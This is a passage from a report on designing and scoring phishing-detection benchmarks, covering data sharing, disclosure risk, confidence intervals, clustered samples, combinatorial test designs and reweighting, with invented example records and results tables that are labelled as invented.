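| Evaluation on the holder's server | the holder | the scores | users have to trust the labels |
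| Federated training | each participant, for its own messages | the finished model | nobody can examine all the data |

OpenPhish requires academic applicants to belong to an accredited institution and do non-commercial research. These rules are understandable for a company that sells the same data, but they exclude independent researchers and developers of commercial filters. phishunt, by contrast, places its output in the public domain, but some of its entries come from feeds with stricter terms, so anyone reusing them in a benchmark should check the original terms too.

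When a large collection cannot be released, its holder can evaluate detectors on its own server. Park and colleagues, for example, cannot release their emails under their agreement with APWG. APWG could run detectors that other people submit and publish the scores without publishing the emails. It would have to limit the number of submissions, because developers could otherwise adjust a detector repeatedly until it fit the hidden test. It should also return only overall results, because a detector could be written to copy private text into its output.

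Li and colleagues tested federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's messages. A central server sends the model to phones or organisations. Each one trains it on its own messages and returns the updated weights. The server then averages the weights and starts another round. They simulated this with 200 phones, a tenth of which took part in each round, and with 20 organisations that took part in every round. Recall was 99.4% for the phones and 99.5% for the organisations, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training. Precision was 99.0% for the phones and 99.3% for both the organisations and ordinary training.

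The phones did worse than these numbers suggest. About 91% of the test messages were spam, so even a large rise in false positives barely affects precision. Based on the size of the test set, the false positive rate was about 10% for the phones and 7.5% for ordinary training. The simulation was also more favourable than real use, because each phone had an average of about 350 labelled messages from a collection that was mostly spam. Real phones have mostly legitimate messages, and few owners label them.

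Federated learning does not solve the testing problem, either. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of the data on the central server to evaluate the model, so somebody still had to share those messages. A benchmark could avoid this by sending a finished detector to each participant, who would run it on local mail and return four counts: attacks caught, attacks missed, legitimate messages flagged and legitimate messages passed. Adding up the counts gives the same recall and false positive rate as a test on the pooled mail. The participants would need to use the same labelling rules, and an independent person should check a sample of each participant's labels.

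### Reproducibility and help for attackers

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can count the pages in PhreshPhish, look for shortcuts and rerun its filters. Researchers would need access to APWG's emails to do the same for the study by Park and colleagues. However, the study's wallet addresses are published, so other researchers can check them against public transaction records.

Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their dataset to improve their methods, but argue that openness does more good than secrecy. This is persuasive for ordinary phishing pages, because attackers wrote them and can often download complete phishing kits for free. A saved copy of last year's fake login page gives attackers little they lack, while it gives researchers a test they can repeat. Developers should still disable the links so that nobody visits a live page by accident.

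Messages that currently get past a named detector are riskier to release, because an attacker could send them almost unchanged. A log of failed attempts would also save the attacker from repeating them. Benchmark developers should give the messages and logs to the detector's maker first and restrict them to vetted researchers until the weakness is fixed. In the meantime, they can publish the scores, the test rules and a few harmless examples.

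## Scores, sample sizes and test design

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so it depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of message in the test. If 0.05% of messages are spam or phishing, a detector that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists two related pitfalls in security research. One is choosing measures that ignore the conditions of use, such as the need for few false alarms. The other is interpreting results without considering how rare attacks are.

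Other scores can also mislead when reported alone. When Dalton and colleagues tested web page detectors at a 0.05% base rate, their linear classifier had higher average precision than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.22 against 0.10). But when both detectors were set to catch 90% of the phishing, Gemini had higher precision (3.9% against 1.5%). The better detector depends on whether the operator wants a short list of likely attacks or wants to catch nearly all attacks.

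### How an average hides a failure

In this invented test of 1,000 attacks and 10,000 legitimate messages, 96% of each class is in English and 4% is in Bengali:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Recall, all attacks | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Recall, English | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Recall, Bengali | 30.0% | 95.0% |
| False positive rate, all legitimate messages | 0.9% | 1.0% |
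| False positive rate, Bengali | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Detector A has the best result on all three overall scores, although it misses 28 of the 40 Bengali attacks and flags a tenth of legitimate Bengali messages. Forty attacks are too few for a precise Bengali score, but this gap is far too large to be due to chance.

According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to leave out small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Leaving out Bengali would hide the failure there, and an "other languages" score could hide it almost as well as the overall average does.

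### Which scores to report

The first score should be recall at a fixed false positive rate. The tester picks a rate that an operator could accept, such as 0.1%, and finds the threshold that flags that share of a separate set of legitimate messages. The same threshold applies to every language and every alteration, unless the operator would also vary it in use. The tester should still report the false positive rate on the test messages, because the threshold is only an estimate. If 10 of 10,000 legitimate messages exceed it, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

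Precision at a stated base rate follows from recall and the false positive rate, using the formula given earlier.

Recall after alteration is the share of valid altered attacks that the detector catches. It should appear beside the recall on the same attacks before alteration. An attack's success rate differs because it usually counts only the messages that the detector caught before alteration. If a detector catches 90 of 100 attacks before alteration, and afterwards catches 60 of those 90 and none of the other 10, its recall after alteration is 60% and the attack's success rate is 33%.

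The next score is the worst result across the attack families. Across four of the alterations that Salman and colleagues tested (added spaces, word substitution, invisible characters and look-alike letters), their BERT caught 82% on average and their LSTM 67%, but BERT's worst result was 41% and the LSTM's was 50%. An attacker who can find out which alteration works best will use it, so the LSTM may be safer against a persistent attacker.

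Chance pulls down a detector's worst result. Suppose a detector's true recall is 80% on each of six families, and each family has its own 300 messages. The lowest of the six measured scores will average about 77%, or about 71% with 30 messages per family. Worst results are therefore comparable only between tests with the same families and similar sample sizes.

The benchmark should also report recall and the false positive rate by language, message form and period, alongside any area-under-time score, and give the number of messages behind each figure. It should use a separate line for results against attackers who could query the detector, which come from the diagonal of a cross-defence table.

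### How many messages a score needs

If a detector catches a share p of n independent attacks, the usual 95% interval for its recall is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The interval is widest when p is 50%. With 300 altered messages it is then about ±5.7 percentage points. With 163, the number of phishing emails in the adversarial set that Ahmed and Pourmoafi used, it is about ±7.7 points. Solving for n gives the number of messages for a chosen margin e:

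n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating a rate of 50% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 385 messages per group. Halving the margin requires about four times as many.

This interval fails for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which they knew the true score. With 100 test items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%. In the translated-email test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all nine phishing emails in Bangla. The usual formula would put its recall at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

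[p + z²÷2n ± z√(p(1 − p)÷n + z²÷4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²÷n), with z = 1.96

For nine out of nine, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 100%.

False alarms need much larger samples because the rates are so low. If a detector flags none of n legitimate messages, the highest false positive rate that is still plausible solves (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, since a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the solution for side effects in small medical trials:

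F = 1 − 0.05^(1÷n)

If a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 messages, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.1%. This bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 3,000 messages are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has only 300, and zero false alarms in one language bounds its false positive rate at only about 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 messages with no false alarms.

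### Related messages count for less

All these formulas assume independent messages, and six altered versions of one email are not independent. If the original is easy to detect, most of its versions probably are too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by adding up how closely the results within each cluster move together. If every cluster has m messages and the average correlation within clusters is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by

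1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a test set has 300 altered messages, six versions of each of 50 originals, and the detector's results on versions of the same original have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The variance of the measured recall is then 3.5 times what it would be with 300 independent messages, so the set gives about as much information as 86 independent messages. At 50% recall, the 95% margin of error grows from 5.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

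Translations of the same question also form a cluster, and treating them as independent understates the standard error. Miller analysed a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages and found that correcting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were also unreliable in small tests, so a benchmark with few clusters needs a Bayesian model of the clusters or, preferably, more original messages.

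A prompted language model may change its verdict on a message from one run to the next, and averaging several runs per message removes some of this noise. But runs on the same message are related, so running 300 messages four times doesn't produce 1,200 independent results. Miller advises averaging the runs for each message, then computing the standard error across messages.

Testing two detectors on the same messages allows a more precise comparison, because their results are correlated. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's two models differed in accuracy by one email in 275, or 0.36 percentage points. If the two accuracy figures are treated as coming from separate samples, the margin of error for the difference is ±8.0 points. Comparing the verdicts email by email, as Miller recommends, narrows it to ±5.0 points, because the models agreed on most of the emails. Neither margin supports a claim that one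 model is more robust, but the narrower one rules out a large difference.

### The cost of crossing every requirement

A benchmark with 10 languages, 4 message forms, 6 attack families and 4 quarters has 10 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 960 groups. With 385 messages in each, it would need 369,600 attacks. Legitimate messages aren't divided by attack family, so they form 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 groups, which would add 480,000 messages at 3,000 per group.

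Software can reduce the number of messages to collect by converting each original into every form and applying every alteration to it. Then 385 originals for each of the 40 pairs of language and quarter would be enough, or 15,400 in total. The messages within each group would still be independent if the originals came from different campaigns. However, people would have to check a sample from each of the 960 groups, and many versions would be artificial, such as a text message turned into a PDF.

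Even a complete set of 960 intervals would produce false leads, because at 95% confidence about 48 would miss the true value by chance. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, selects which groups to display by combining a ranking by the size of the gap with a ranking by the strength of the statistical evidence for it. Benchmark developers could do the same, then retest the worst groups on new messages before publishing any claim about them.

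### Testing only some combinations

Software testers have a long-established way to avoid testing every combination. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe designs in which every pair of values, or every triple, appears in at least one test. For the benchmark above, the smallest such designs are:

| What the design covers | Groups | Attacks at 385 per group |
|---|---:|---:|
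| Every single value | 10 | 3,850 |
| Every pair | 60 | 23,100 |
| Every triple | 240 | 92,400 |
| Everything | 960 | 369,600 |

The pair design needs at least 60 groups, one for each combination of the 10 languages and 6 attack families. Sixty are enough if the forms and quarters rotate through those combinations in a suitable pattern.

The argument for testing only pairs or triples of values comes from data on software failures. In a NASA application, 67% of the failures depended on just one value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. But Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for phishing detectors, which learn from examples and may fail in less orderly ways.

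The pair design has two main weaknesses. First, it misses failures that need three conditions. A detector might handle Hindi, images and added spaces in any pair but fail on Hindi text with added spaces inside an image, perhaps because its OCR joins the wrong letters. The 60 groups cover only 60 of the 240 combinations of language, form and attack, so a failure confined to one combination has a three in four chance of being missed. Second, a low score is hard to explain. Each pair of language and attack appears with only one form and in only one quarter, so any of these four conditions could be responsible. Testers can start with the 60 groups and then add variants of the low-scoring ones that each change one condition.

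Many benchmarks start from whatever messages the developers can find. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei propose measuring how many combinations an existing test set covers. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the same measure to machine learning and counts only valid combinations. Invisible characters inside a picture, for example, are not valid, because the picture looks the same without them. Continuous quantities such as language share must first be divided into ranges. The design above has 204 pairs of values, so a set with 180 of them covers 88%. One message is enough for a pair to count as covered, so developers should also publish how many messages contain each pair.

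For groups that stay small, the structured regression paper estimates performance from a model of all the groups together, and it reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This helps fill gaps, but because the model uses information from similar groups, it may hide a failure unique to one of them, which is the most important kind for a robustness test to detect.

### Estimating harm and finding weaknesses

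As with language quotas, a test set can match real traffic to estimate harm in use, or balance its groups to find weaknesses. Suppose a detector's recall is 96% on plain text, 88% on PDFs, 80% on images and 50% on QR codes, and these make up 93%, 4%, 2.5% and 0.5% of an operator's attacks. Two sets of 1,600 attacks would perform as follows:

| | Traffic-weighted set | Balanced set |
|---|---:|---:|
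| QR code attacks in the set | 8 | 400 |
| 95% interval for QR code recall | 22% to 78% | 45% to 55% |
| Unweighted recall | about 95% | 78.5% |
| Margin for recall in traffic | ±1.0 point | ±1.8 points, after reweighting |

Reweighting, as in the earlier Hinglish example, turns the balanced set's results into an estimate for this operator:

recall in traffic = Σ (group's share of real attacks × recall in that group)

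Reweighting the balanced set's scores gives 0.93 × 96% + 0.04 × 88% + 0.025 × 80% + 0.005 × 50%, or 95.1%. The margin of error is wider than the traffic-weighted set's because plain-text attacks carry 93% of the weight, but the balanced set contains only 400 of them. Reweighting is reliable only if the attacks within each group resemble those the operator receives, and it can't produce a score for a group missing from the test.

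The best source of weights is a random sample of incoming messages labelled by people. An operator who has only the attacks the detector caught will underestimate how common the groups it detects poorly are. Dividing each group's confirmed catches by the detector's recall on that group roughly corrects this. If a filter caught 950 English attacks at 98% recall and 30 Hinglish ones at 60%, the true numbers were probably near 969 and 50. Hinglish then makes up 4.9% of the attacks, compared with 3.1% of the catches.

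When nobody knows the weights, testers can publish a range for recall. If QR codes make up between 0.3% and 3% of attacks in the example, and plain text's share changes to compensate, recall is between 93.9% and 95.1%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With no information about the weights, recall could be anywhere from 50% to 96%.

Weights for attack families are the least trustworthy because attackers decide how often to use each family. Look-alike letters may appear in one attack in a thousand today and in most attacks after someone discovers that a popular filter misses them. A weighted average therefore suits languages and forms better than attack families, for which the worst result is more informative.

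### A sample record and results table

This invented record contains the main information that users need to compute and check the scores:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and parent | 2026Q3-0417-c, altered from 2026Q3-0417 |
| Label and evidence | phishing; two reviewers agreed, and the saved page asks for a bank password |
| Source | an employee report after the company's filter let the email through |
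| Campaign | C-092; 38 emails reported, 2 kept |
| Time received | 14 August 2026, 09:12 UTC, from the receiving server |
| Language | 12 Hindi words in Latin letters, 7 English, 4 neutral; positions of all switches; request in Hindi |
| Form | PDF with a QR code; original file, screenshot and checked transcript |
| Destination | decoded address (disabled), redirects, and the page as captured at 09:15 on a phone browser |
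| Author | original: unknown; alteration: program, with its version |
| Alteration | added spaces in four words |
| Attacker's feedback | none; simulated attack with no queries |
| Validity | QR code unchanged and readable; three of three readers understood the request; arrived intact; label confirmed |
| Lookups | saved blocklist and domain results from the time of capture |
| Split | sealed test; not in the anchor set |

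The next table shows results for an invented detector on a balanced set of 2,000 attacks, each from a different campaign, and 30,000 legitimate messages. Both classes are spread evenly over ten languages. A real table would also give the detector's name and version, the test date and the threshold, and list every language, form, family and quarter.

| Score | Messages | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
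| False positive rate | 30,000 | 0.08% | 0.05–0.12% |
| Recall at that rate | 2,000 | 92.0% | 90.7–93.1% |
| Recall, reweighted to 90% English attacks | 2,000 | 96.4% | 94.3–98.6% |
| Precision at a 0.5% base rate, balanced languages | 32,000 | 85% | about 80–90% |
| Recall, lowest language (Bengali) | 200 | 74.0% | 67.5–79.6% |
| False positive rate, Bengali | 3,000 | 0.30% | 0.16–0.57% |
| Recall, lowest form (QR codes) | 500 | 83.0% | 79.5–86.0% |
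| Recall, latest quarter | 500 | 88.0% | 84.9–90.6% |
| Recall before alteration, subset | 300 | 92.0% | 88.4–94.6% |
| Recall after alteration, mean of six families | 1,800 from 300 originals | 78.0% | 74.7–81.3% |
| Recall, worst family (look-alike letters) | 300 | 59.0% | 53.4–64.4% |
| Recall after attackers had 200 queries per message | 100 | 46.0% | 36.6–55.7% |

The interval for the mean over six families allows for a correlation of 0.4 among versions of the same original. Without that correction it would be 76.1–79.9%, which is too narrow. The precision interval reflects only the uncertainty in the false positive rate, whose relative uncertainty is much larger than that of recall.
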